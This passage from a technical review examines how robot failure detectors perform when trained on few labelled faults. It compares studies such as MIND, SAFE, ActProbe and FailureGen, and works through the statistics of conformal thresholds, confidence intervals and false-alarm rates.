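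Several precautions would help against both accidents and sabotage. The software can prompt a second person to confirm any safe label on a frame with a high novelty score. It can also keep a fixed set of recorded hazards, rescore them after every update and reject the update if any of them no longer raises an alarm. Where people could be hurt, such as when a hand is in the way, it is more cautious to use a separate safety system that the supervisor's labels can't change.

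### Limiting the damage

A labelled fault can't reduce the recall of a detector that never learns from it. The robot can therefore run a detector trained only on normal data alongside the one that uses the labelled fault, and stop if either raises an alarm. In the experiment with tops and shirts, this combination would catch at least 92% of boots and 71% of shirts. Its average recall over the nine classes would be at least 59%, compared with 35% for the normal-only detector and 43% for the one that uses the labelled fault. However, the false alarm rate could be as high as 10%, since each detector contributes up to 5%.

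ILeSiA's own novelty term can't replace a separate novelty detector, because it also depends on the labels. The separate detector would have to ignore new safe labels, or a hand mislabelled as safe would disable both detectors. But then the supervisor couldn't silence a false alarm from a new shadow by pressing a button. A reasonable compromise would be to add safe frames to the novelty detector only after someone has reviewed them.

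A compact normal region doesn't reliably protect a detector from a misleading label. Liznerski and colleagues conclude from the coloured-digit experiment that specialised anomaly detectors are less prone to bias than ordinary classifiers, but they trained only an ordinary classifier on the blue anomalies. The hypersphere classifier has a compact normal region, yet in tests by Ye and colleagues its recall on boots fell from 92% to 27% when shirts were the labelled anomaly. A closed boundary can't help if training moves the boots inside it. ILeSiA keeps its encoder fixed while it learns from labels, which at least prevents that movement.

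Varied examples worked better. With equal numbers of shirts and sneakers, Deep SAD recovered almost all of its lost recall on footwear and still detected pullovers and coats well. Even when sneakers made up a tenth of the labelled anomalies, it caught nearly all sneakers. But recall on trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers, fell to 5% with the equal mixture. A supervisor who has labelled two kinds of fault therefore can't assume that the detector will still catch a third.

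#### Leaving out one type of fault

An engineer can find such losses before the robot is in use by leaving each type of fault out of training in turn. For picking up a peg, the engineer would train one detector without the missing-peg examples, another without the turned pegs and another without the caught cables. The engineer then tests each detector on the fault it has not seen and compares its recall with that of a detector trained only on normal examples, at the same false alarm rate. If its recall is lower, the other labels have made that fault harder to detect.

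Vanc and colleagues ran part of this test by leaving out hands and clutter, which are relatively easy to notice. Training on the missing peg and leaving out the turned peg would be a harder test, and an operator would learn more from it about subtle faults. Robots with many tasks need a longer list of fault types. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* labels ten, including wrong objects, failed grasps and robots that get stuck, and these could be the groups to leave out.

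Incidental features should also differ between the training and test recordings. If the same dark glove appears in both, a detector that has learned only to recognise the glove will pass. Testing on a different day, with different gloves and at another stage of the task, makes this shortcut much easier to find.

These comparisons can require many test cases. Ye and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of cases needed to estimate $\xi$ to within $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of anomalies. Under this bound, halving the error takes four times as many cases, and reducing the share of anomalies from 10% to 1% takes about a hundred times as many. The bound is probably pessimistic, since in their largest simulation the estimates varied only about twice as much with 1% anomalies as with 20%. Even so, staging faults for the test is far more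 efficient than waiting for them to happen.

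## Detectors trained on a handful of robot failures

Most of the evidence so far on learning from few labels comes from photographs or from one arm that replays a fixed motion. Robot studies from 2025 and 2026 trained detectors for learned policies, which handle several tasks and can fail in more ways. An example in these studies is a recording of one failed run. The detectors learned from 11 to 193 such runs in the papers that give a count.

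### Eleven failures on a real robot

The smallest failure counts come from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026). Its detector, MIND, works on the activations of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. It applies a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. On the robot, the dictionary for the policy's vision-language part had 8,192 directions, of which 30 to 40 were typically active at once. The researchers named directions after facts about the task, such as "the hand will close next", and kept a name only if the fact was true at least 90% of the time the direction was active. Neither step uses labels that mark runs as successes or failures.

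For each named direction, MIND records five numbers at every step. One is whether the direction is active now. Three more give the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and the last measures how often it has recently switched on and off. These numbers form a long vector $z_t$, and the failure score is linear in it:

$$s_t = w^\top z_t + w_0$$

Logistic regression fits the weights $w$, treating frames from successful runs as normal and frames after the onset of failure in failed runs as failures. The fit excludes earlier frames from failed runs, when the robot may still be acting correctly. MIND raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

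A linear score also makes the alarm easy to explain. If $\bar z$ is the average of $z_t$ over successful frames and $\bar s$ is its score, then

$$s_t - \bar s = \sum_j w_j (z_{t,j} - \bar z_j)$$

and the largest terms identify the directions that caused the alarm. A language model turns them into a short note for the operator. On the real robot, these notes named the right failure in only three of the eight cases that the researchers could check on one of the tasks.

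That task was to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. A Franka arm with a robotic hand, controlled by the policy $\pi_{0.5}$, failed in 11 of 19 attempts. In a second task, stacking two cups inside a third, it failed in 14 of 22. Ahmed and colleagues fitted the detector on all the attempts but one, tested it on the remaining attempt, and repeated this for every attempt. Each fit therefore used at most 11 failures for the pot task or 14 for the cup task, and at most 8 successes for either.

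The AUROC was 0.70 on the stove task (95% interval 0.44 to 0.95) and 0.60 on the cups (0.33 to 0.86). Both intervals include 0.5, the chance level. A similar detector that used the full activation vectors scored 0.74 and 0.61, so the dictionary made little difference to detection on these tasks.

Some other versions of MIND did better. One that averages three kinds of score reached 0.84 on the stove task, catching 8 of the 11 failures and raising one false alarm in 8 successes. Its median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt. Another version, with a separate detector for each group of inputs, reached 0.70 on the cups, catching 8 of 14 failures, again with one false alarm. The researchers defined all the versions before fitting any, but they picked these two by their results, a different one for each task. The version that did best on two of the three OpenVLA task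 sets in simulation scored 0.68 and 0.43 on the robot. An engineer choosing a version in advance should expect scores closer to the original 0.70 and 0.60.

The cup failures also show that the number of examples can be misleading. All 14 came from a single arrangement of the cups, yet the better version detected all six second-cup failures and missed all four first-cup failures. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the detector had learned. The other examples were therefore of little use for detecting them.

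### How much of the failure the recording contains

In simulation, MIND did far better with the same policy, catching 99% of 77 held-out failures and raising a false alarm in 3% of 88 successes. The researchers had recorded 198 failures in total in simulation, so the obvious explanation for the gap is that they recorded too few on the real robot.

They tested this explanation with a design they wrote down beforehand. From simulated runs of another policy, OpenVLA, they drew random subsets of 8 successes and either 11 or 14 failures, and again tested on one run at a time. They still took the dictionary and its names from the full data and trained only the alarm on the small subset. The median AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00. They also refitted the robot's detectors on 6, 10 or 14 attempts and found no improvement with more attempts, but the results varied by about 0.1 between draws, which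 could hide a small improvement.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to how much of each failure the robot recorded. A simulated run continues to its step limit after it goes wrong, so 64% to 66% of the frames in OpenVLA's failed runs came after the failure began. On the real robot, the operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, and only 9% to 14% of its frames came after the failure began. The recordings of all 11 stove failures therefore contain only about 22 seconds of failure in total.

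A longer recording helps, even though neighbouring frames are nearly identical, because the later seconds of a failure can show new behaviour. In its first two seconds, a missed grasp may look much like a slow successful one. After that, the arm may move to the pot with an empty gripper, hover there, or go back and try again.

The running averages in $z_t$ also take time to change. Suppose MIND records a frame at each of the robot's 20 steps per second, so that its longest window covers 3.2 seconds. If a direction is always active until the failure and never afterwards, its average over that window is still 24/64, or 0.375, when the operator stops the arm two seconds later. It would reach zero only if the attempt continued for another 1.2 seconds. Removing these averages and the switching rate lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.89 to 0.81 on one set of simulated tasks and from 0.92 to 0.79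 on another.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The small subsets came from a different policy, in a simulator that can detect exactly when an object slips. Every attempt also served as both a training example and a test run, so stopping early shortened both, and a score with only two seconds to rise may never reach the threshold.

Results from a third policy, LingBot-VLA, suggest that how much of each test run the detector sees can by itself make a large difference to its score. The detector saw only the opening frames of each run. On a task with 91 recorded failures, its AUROC was 0.58, because 58 of the failures happened later, after both arms had grasped a pot. On a task with only 24 failures, it was 0.72, because the failing arm never reached the bell it was supposed to press. One could separate the effects of shortening the training and test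 runs by cutting the simulated training failures to two seconds after onset but leaving the test runs whole. Ahmed and colleagues don't report such a test.

Anyone who stages failures to train a detector should let them continue for as long as it is safe. This matters more for failures that develop through the robot's own movements than for a fault such as a missing peg, which is visible to the camera before anything goes wrong.

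### Tasks the detector has not seen

SAFE, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a small neural network to predict at every step whether a run will fail. The network's input is the activations just before the policy's final layer, and its training label is the outcome of the whole run. Later studies use SAFE as a baseline, so their results show how well it works with few examples and on new tasks.

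*ActProbe* compares SAFE with a detector that doesn't use the policy's activations or the camera image. This detector measures how much the new plan disagrees with the previous one and how large the planned movements are. A small network with memory combines these two numbers with the time and a numerical summary of the instruction. Both detectors were trained on up to 50 runs per task, but the paper doesn't report how many of those runs failed.

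The experiments covered tabletop tasks in LIBERO and household tasks in RoboCasa. The unseen-task tests used tasks left out of training, three in LIBERO and seven in RoboCasa. The table gives each detector's AUROC using only the first quarter of a run.

| Policy and simulator | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | *ActProbe*, seen tasks | *ActProbe*, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.801 | 0.714 |
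| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| Average | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.738 |

On seen tasks, the two detectors are about equally good. On unseen tasks, SAFE loses 12 points on average and the movement-based detector only 2. This is probably because activations also encode the objects and the scene, and a network with few examples can easily learn those instead of the signs of failure. The movement-based detector uses only two numbers about movement, so it is much less likely to make this mistake.

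Scores for whole runs are much higher, at 0.88 to 0.99 on unseen tasks, but they probably overstate how well the detector recognises failing behaviour. Time is one of its inputs, and failed runs continue to the time limit while successful ones end sooner. Late in a run, the detector could identify many failures from the elapsed time alone.

The movement-based detector did poorly on a real robot. The researchers trained a version on simulated runs of GR00T, set its threshold in simulation too, and tested it on recordings of a humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. It judged 11 of 24 attempts correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE. Because each attempt either succeeded or failed, one of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, must be right on at least 12. The paper doesn't report missed failures and false alarms separately, so it's unclear whether a different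 threshold would have helped.

### Scenes that have changed

A detector may also have to monitor a familiar task in a changed scene. To prepare SAFE for this, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added distracting objects or clutter to the training scenes, reworded the instruction, or did both. They then ran the policy again, labelled the outcomes, and used these extra runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold.

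On a real Franka arm running the policy $\pi_0$, ordinary SAFE learned from 27 failures and 17 successes, and the changed scenes added 26 failures and 6 successes. With a second policy, $\pi_0$-FAST, there were 22 ordinary failures and 18 from changed scenes. The test runs included new objects and tasks, and different lighting and starting positions.

Rajaprakash and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over a range of thresholds. The extra runs raised it from 0.41 to 0.54 for $\pi_0$ and from 0.75 to 0.81 for $\pi_0$-FAST. A detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.73 and 0.77 on the same tests, so the improved detector was still worse than constant alarms for $\pi_0$ and only slightly better for $\pi_0$-FAST. Constant alarms score well on F1 here because most of the test runs failed (about 58% and 62%, as those scores imply). The paper's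 "ROC-AUC" values, such as 0.38 for $\pi_0$, are not comparable with the AUROCs given elsewhere, because they cover only the part of the curve that the chosen thresholds reached.

The improved detector also learned from about twice as many failures, so part of the gain may come from quantity instead of variety. In simulation, the detector generally did worse when the researchers used a wider mix of changes, including coloured lighting, new table surfaces and instructions in the passive voice, than when they used distracting objects and simple paraphrases. This suggests that variety alone is not enough. In these simulations, they also rejected any new training run in which the arm's path nearly matched one they already had. This is sensible when labels are scarce, because a near-copy takes as much work to record as a distinct run and the detector learns little from it.

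Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a detector on one kind of visual change and tested it on another. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered OpenVLA's success from 57 to 17 of 100 runs on five simulated tasks. They then fitted a logistic regression to the activations in one of the network's layers, recorded under this occlusion, to separate the steps just before a failure from earlier steps of the same failed runs.

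The best of the three layers Mahato and Ren tried gave an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the policy's actions changed under small changes to the image scored 0.496. But the test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so the detector could have recognised a scene that came shortly before a failure in training without learning anything general about failure. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and describe the result as separation in hindsight, not prediction.

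Logistic regression's AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered, even though the tasks and starting positions were the same. A much simpler detector, which used only the direction from the average successful run to the average failed run, dropped only slightly, from 0.654 to 0.635. Logistic regression's lead over it shrank from 32 points to 5. Most of what logistic regression had learned beyond the average difference was apparently specific to the covered images.

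The detector also raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run when nobody had altered the image. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from such runs, so about 5% of ordinary steps lie above it, and a run with hundreds of steps will usually contain several warnings. Some may have been justified, because OpenVLA often fails even with a clear view. Still, a supervisor who has to check the robot three times per run will soon stop paying attention.

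### Generating failures from recorded ones

If a robot has only a few recorded failures, synthetic ones may add some of the missing variety. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that a detector trained entirely in simulation, with its threshold set on real runs, had an average F1 score of 0.52 on a real robot. A detector that used only real runs for both training and setting the threshold scored 0.48.

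*FailureGen* describes a more direct approach that starts from the robot's own failures. The researchers fine-tuned a Cosmos world model to predict video from a starting image and the arms' movements, using 66 real recordings of the two-armed robot that handles reels, 29 of them failures. They then took the movements from 27 failed runs and combined each with the starting images of two successful runs. Generating every combination twice, with different random seeds, gave 108 candidate videos of just over three seconds each. They selected 75 clips, which came from 23 of the original failures and 26 successful runs. Human reviewers checked the videos.

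The selected clips show 18 missed pickups, 27 slips during pickup and 30 drops while one arm passes the reel to the other. The researchers tested their detectors on a separate recording session with 36 real failures and 41 episodes without a failure.

| Training data | Training updates | Failure events detected | Fault-free episodes with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | None | 25 of 36 | 41 of 41 |
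| Real, 1 normal moment per failure moment | 135 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 41 |
| Real, 5 normal moments per failure moment | 400 | 28 of 36 | 5 of 41 |
| Real and 75 synthetic clips | 295 | 33 of 36 | 0 of 41 |

The better detector trained on real data alone had 78% recall and a 12% false alarm rate. Adding the clips raised recall to 92% and lowered the false alarm rate to zero. The new detector caught every slip and drop but missed 3 of the 14 failed pickups.

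The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic clips, because the detector trained with them also had its own training settings. The two detectors trained only on real data learned from the same failures, yet different settings led one to catch seven more events than the other, which is more than the five added with synthetic clips. The researchers also corrected some test labels after looking at false positives, which could favour one detector over another even though they scored all of them on the same final labels.

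The numbers are also small. The new detector detected five more events and raised five fewer false alarms. If two detectors were equally good, five differences would all favour the same one by chance about once in 16 times. The two improvements together are stronger evidence than either alone, but a second recording session would be more convincing.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two general vision-language models on three other tasks. Synthetic clips raised the smaller model's recall from 82.5% to 96.7% on failures to put a can in a drawer. On failures to place a vial and a test tube in a rack, the smaller model's recall stayed at 53.3%, and the larger model's rose only from 43.3% to 48.3%. A tube just outside its slot covers few pixels, like a misplaced peg, and is harder to see than a can on the table.

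Synthetic clips can make a detector rely less on the incidental features of one recording, because they show the same failure with other reels and in other positions. But they start from recorded failures, so they add little information about kinds of failure the robot has never recorded. Combining one recorded failure with many successful scenes would be a natural way to extend a single example, but *FailureGen* doesn't test this, and its world model had already learned from all 29 training failures.

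### Comparing the studies

The table gives recall and false alarms where the papers report them. The MIND rows for the real robot use the better versions that the researchers chose after seeing the results.

| Detector | Failures used in training | Test conditions | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND, stove task (Ahmed and colleagues) | At most 11 | Same task, real robot | 8 of 11 (73%) | 1 of 8 successes (13%) |
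| MIND, cup task (Ahmed and colleagues) | At most 14 | Same task, real robot | 8 of 14 (57%) | 1 of 8 successes (13%) |
| SAFE with $\pi_0$ (Rajaprakash and colleagues) | 27 | New objects, tasks and lighting, real robot | Not given; F1 of 0.41 | Not given |
| SAFE with changed scenes, $\pi_0$ (Rajaprakash and colleagues) | 53 | The same | Not given; F1 of 0.54 | Not given |
| Movement-based detector (*ActProbe*) | Not given | Two new tasks, new robot | Not given; 11 of 24 verdicts correct | Not given |
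| Logistic regression (Mahato and Ren) | Up to 83 | Same tasks and starting positions, simulation | Not given; AUROC of 0.972 | 3.32 warnings per run with an unaltered image |
| Real failures only (*FailureGen*) | 29 | Same task, new session, real robot | 28 of 36 (78%) | 5 of 41 episodes (12%) |
| Real and synthetic failures (*FailureGen*) | 29, plus 75 clips | The same | 33 of 36 (92%) | 0 of 41 episodes |

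Detectors trained on more failures did not always get better results. *FailureGen* got better results with 29 real failures than Rajaprakash and colleagues did with 53, probably because its robot repeated one task while theirs faced new objects and new tasks. The studies also differ in their policies, measures and share of failed runs, so any closer ranking would be unreliable.

None of these studies trained a detector on a single failure, and their results can't be extrapolated to that case. They pool failures of different kinds, so a set of 29 may contain ten of one kind and eight of another. They also start from large pretrained networks, and their detectors mostly detect failures that have already begun. Vanc and colleagues' claim concerns a new fault that a camera can see, such as a cable in the gripper, on an arm whose normal movements hardly vary. That case is easier in some respects,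 so weak results from a policy that performs many tasks don't refute the claim.

The existing recordings would allow a more direct test. All 11 stove failures involved the lid, so an engineer could train 11 detectors, each on the same successes and a different one of these failures, and test each on the other ten failures. The engineer would also have to keep some successes out of training to measure false alarms. The variation in the detectors' results would show how much performance depends on which failure the robot happens to record first.

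## How many examples a threshold and a guarantee need

Suppose one of the detectors trained on a single stove failure caught all ten of the others. Its true miss rate could still be about 25%, because a detector that misses a quarter of all failures has a 6% chance of catching ten in a row.

Engineers need labelled faults to train the score, set the threshold and test the finished detector. One example can be enough to train a useful score if faults of that kind look alike. Setting a threshold that misses at most 5% of faults on average takes 19 more examples. Showing with 95% confidence that the finished detector misses fewer than 5% takes at least 59 test faults.

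### Setting the threshold from labelled faults

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold using only the order of past scores. Suppose the score function is already fixed, and the supervisor has recorded $n$ faults that played no part in training it, with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The rule puts the threshold at the lowest of them,

$$\tau = \min(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

and raises an alarm if a new score is at least $\tau$. The detector then misses a new fault only if its score is lower than all $n$ earlier ones.

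The faults are *exchangeable* if every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable, so that nothing marks out the new fault from the labelled ones. Each of the $n+1$ faults then has the same chance of having the lowest score, and

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With one labelled fault the limit is 50%, with four it is 20%, with 19 it is 5% and with 99 it is 1%. The limit holds for any score, even a useless one, but a useless score will cause many false alarms. An engineer with more faults can set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, which gives a limit of $k/(n+1)$. Setting it at the second lowest of 39 scores also gives 5%, and that threshold depends less on one odd recording.

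The same fault can't both train the score and set the threshold. ILeSiA, for example, gives a labelled fault a score near 1, and a threshold at that level would miss almost every other fault. Forty frames of one hand also count as only one fault. Counting them as 40 would suggest a limit of 2.4%, but one fault supports a limit of only 50%.

A cleverer rule can't get much more out of one example. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove that if a rule uses only the order of the scores and keeps the miss rate below $\epsilon$ whatever their distribution, its false alarm rate is at least

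$$1 - (n+1)\epsilon$$

With one labelled fault and a target miss rate of 5%, the lowest possible false alarm rate is 90%. A rule can meet the target by sounding the alarm at random in 90% of cases and applying the threshold in the other 10%, where it misses half the faults. Luo and colleagues prove this limit only for rules based on the order of the scores, but they conjecture that it holds for all rules. A rule that assumes more, such as a bell-shaped distribution with a known spread, can do better if the assumption is true.

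A detector given only one labelled fault may still work well. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 and no calibration, ILeSiA detected most of the hands and cables in its tests. But one example isn't enough to establish in advance that the miss rate will be low.

### Driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues tested a version of this rule on recorded traffic. A prediction model estimated where other road users would go, and the system warned the driver if one of them seemed likely to come too close. To keep the examples exchangeable, the researchers drew only one trajectory from each scene. They repeated every test with 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases.

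The calibration sets held 50 to 70 unsafe situations from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, and about 50 from a dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was well below 1%. Luo and colleagues found that slightly more than the minimum number of examples is enough in practice, and they suggest about 30 for a 5% miss rate.

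They also tested the rule on simulated grasps, using a network that predicts whether a gripper will pick up an object. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of the failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of the successful ones. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and raised false alarms on 4%. When the researchers replaced the network's prediction with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%. A random score can't distinguish failed grasps from successful ones, so catching 95% of the failures means stopping about 95% of the successes too.

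The rule uses only the scores of unsafe cases, so the share of such cases in the calibration data doesn't matter. Luo and colleagues deleted safe examples from their data and found no real change in performance. An engineer can therefore stage 19 faults in an afternoon instead of waiting months for them to happen. The staged faults still have to resemble the real ones. If the engineer always holds a hand in the middle of the image, the threshold may be too high for a hand at the edge.

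### Average guarantees and certified detectors

The 5% limit is an average over all the sets of 19 faults that the supervisor might have recorded. An engineer has only one set, and the faults in it may all happen to be easy ones. If the faults are independent, the probability that the resulting detector has a miss rate above $p$ is at most

$$(1-p)^n$$

because this happens only if none of the $n$ labelled faults comes from the lowest-scoring share $p$ of all faults. With 19 faults, there can be a 38% chance that the detector misses more than 5% of future faults and a 14% chance that it misses more than 10%. With one fault and no tied scores, every miss rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

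A *calibration-conditional* guarantee limits this risk for the particular calibration set in use. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this guarantee requires the scores to be independent and come from the same distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the engineer needs at least 59 examples, the smallest $n$ for which $0.95^n \le 0.05$.

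Showing with 95% confidence that a finished detector misses at most 5% of faults also takes 59 independent trials, with the fault detected in every one. A detector with a 5% miss rate would catch all 59 faults with a probability of only 4.8%. At the same confidence level, one detection in one trial rules out only miss rates above 95%.

| Faults | Average miss rate with the threshold at the lowest score, at most | Miss rate ruled out with 95% confidence if a fixed detector catches them all |
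|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Above 95% |
| 5 | 17% | Above 45% |
| 19 | 5% | Above 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | Above 5% |
| 299 | 0.3% | Above 1% |

Luo and colleagues make the gap between the two guarantees look wider than it is. They argue that the number of examples needed to verify a fixed detector grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, whereas the conformal rule needs about $1/\epsilon$. For a 5% miss rate and 95% confidence, their formula gives 600 faults. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores how little the results vary when misses are rare. If the detector misses nothing in the test, an exact calculation gives 59 faults, or about $3/\epsilon$.

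But a test that allows no misses is hard to pass. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 faults. Allowing one miss raises the number of trials needed to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. The engineer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level.

Which guarantee is more useful depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will have at most one collision, so an average rate is enough for them. A company with a large fleet has more reason to worry that many warnings will fail together, as does a factory that copies one detector, with one threshold, to a hundred robot arms.

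Luo and colleagues looked for such clusters of failures in the Lyft data and described the variation between test runs as very low. At a limit of 4%, the variance of the miss rate was 0.0019, a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. With about 50 calibration cases and a similar number of test cases, even independent faults would produce a spread of around four points. The result is therefore no evidence of strongly correlated misses, but a detector with a nominal miss rate of 4% could easily miss 8% of faults in a particular test.

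### How precise ILeSiA's results are

Vanc and colleagues tested ILeSiA on 100 novel faults, enough to estimate its recall but not to pin it down. A *Wilson interval* gives the range of true recall rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result. If $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ faults that the detector caught, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

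| Skill | Novel faults caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Peg | 32 of 38 | 84% | 70–93% |
| Open Door | 36 of 39 | 92% | 80–97% |
| Place Peg | 17 of 23 | 74% | 54–87% |

On Place Peg, the GP could plausibly miss anywhere from one in eight novel faults to almost half. The baseline neural network caught 12 of the same 23 faults, which gives an interval of 33% to 71% for its detection rate. The two detectors' intervals overlap, so the GP's lead on this skill alone is uncertain, though comparing them fault by fault would be a better test.

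The intervals are also too narrow if faults in the same run resemble each other. The 100 faults came from only 30 runs, with 8 to 11 runs per skill, so a Pick Peg run contained about four. If the same hand enters the image four times in one run, the detector will probably catch it every time or miss it every time. For $m$ faults per run with a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective number of independent faults is about

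$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 38 Pick Peg faults would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 60–95%. The paper doesn't report results by run, so the actual correlation is unknown. Recording many short runs with one fault each would give a more precise estimate.

Even a narrow interval would apply only to hands and clutter like those in the test. Vanc and colleagues chose these faults, and other novel faults could be much easier or harder to detect.

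### Fault types that have not happened yet

A log of past faults can give some idea of how often new kinds will appear. Suppose the log contains $n$ faults, and $N_1$ of them are the only example of their type. If someone removed one fault at random, it would be new to the remaining log only if its type occurred once. The share of such faults is therefore an estimate of the probability that the next fault will be of a new type:

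$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}$$

The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next fault will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of faults. For example, a log of ten faults might contain four missing pegs, three turned pegs, one hand, one caught cable and one dropped screwdriver. Three types occur once, so the estimated probability is 30%.

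If all ten faults were of different types, the estimate would be 100%, because the log would contain no repeats, and repeats are the only evidence that the list of types is nearly complete. The next fault could still be of a known type. A robot that has logged exactly one example of each fault type would get the same estimate, however well it had learned from each example.

Such a log is also weak evidence of how many types remain. Suppose five faults have occurred, all different. This would happen 58% of the time if there were 20 equally common types, and 99% of the time if there were a thousand. The log is reasonably consistent with both numbers, but the detector would have 15 types left to learn in the first case and 995 in the second.

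The estimate works only for faults that occur naturally. If an engineer stages one missing peg, one turned peg and one caught cable, the counts reflect only the engineer's plan. Staged faults are useful for setting a threshold for known types, but estimating how often new types appear requires a log from normal use. If two of the 50 faults in such a log are each the only example of their type, new types probably account for about 4% of faults.

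### Limiting false alarms

Most robot detectors set their threshold from normal runs because these are much easier to collect than faults. By the same argument about order, if the threshold is the highest score reached in 19 successful runs, the next successful run will exceed it with a probability of at most 5%. This limits false alarms but not misses, since no faults were used to set the threshold.

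The calculation has to treat a whole run as one case, because even a low false-alarm rate per frame adds up over a run. If a run had 300 independent frames, keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% would require a rate of about 0.017% per frame. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true requirement is less strict, but nobody knows by how much. Römer and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the highest score from each calibration run and setting the threshold from those scores.

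A constant threshold has to be high enough for the most variable part of the task, which makes it too lenient elsewhere. A *time-varying threshold* follows the usual course of the score. Let $s_t^{(i)}$ be the score at step $t$ of calibration run $i$, $\mu_t$ the average score at that step and $\sigma_t$ a measure of how much it varies. Zhang and colleagues find the largest relative deviation in each run,

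$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(i)} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

and choose a value $q$ that only a small share of the runs exceed. The threshold at step $t$ is then

$$\tau_t = \mu_t + q\,\sigma_t$$

Suppose the average score is 0.1 with a spread of 0.02 while the arm approaches the peg, and 0.3 with a spread of 0.1 during the grasp. If $q$ is 3, the threshold is 0.16 during the approach and 0.6 during the grasp. A score of 0.4 during the approach then raises an alarm, which it would not do with a constant threshold of 0.6. In the examples in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the threshold was also lower at the start of a run, when successful runs were most alike, and higher in the middle.

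The exact guarantee depends on how the calibration runs are used. Xu and colleagues use one group of runs to estimate $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ and another to choose $q$. If the same runs are used for both, as in the formulas of Zhang and colleagues, the band fits those runs slightly better than it will fit a new one. The difference is small when there are many runs, but a robot with only 20 may not have enough to split into two groups.

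Small calibration sets also limit the choice of false alarm rate. With ten runs, even a threshold above all the scores guarantees only that the false alarm rate is at most 1/11, or about 9%. A program will still compute a 95th percentile from ten scores, and the engineer may believe that the false alarm rate is 5%. The usual correction sets the threshold at the score ranked $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, where $n$ is the number of runs and $\alpha$ is the desired rate, and gives no threshold if that rank is higher than $n$. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector based on the objects in a scene, leaves out this correction and therefore treats its stated error level as approximate.

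To get a stable threshold from few runs, Ward and colleagues fit it on a random half of the normal runs, repeat this 32 times and average the results. Averaging makes the threshold less dependent on one unlucky split, but the standard proof doesn't cover an averaged threshold.

### How many alarms are real

The guarantee covers how often successful runs raise an alarm, so a false alarm rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are real. That share also depends on how often faults occur. *SAFE* could mislead readers on this point by describing an alarm as grounds to "declare a failure with nominal confidence" $1-\alpha$.

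Suppose 1% of runs contain a fault, and the detector has 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. In 10,000 runs there are 100 faults, of which it catches 95, and 9,900 normal runs, of which it stops 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.95}{0.01 \times 0.95 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 16\%$$

Tests with many staged faults make this problem hard to see. A third of the runs in ILeSiA's Open Door tests failed, and with that share of faults, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be real. In daily use, where faults are rarer, its supervisor would reject five out of six alarms.

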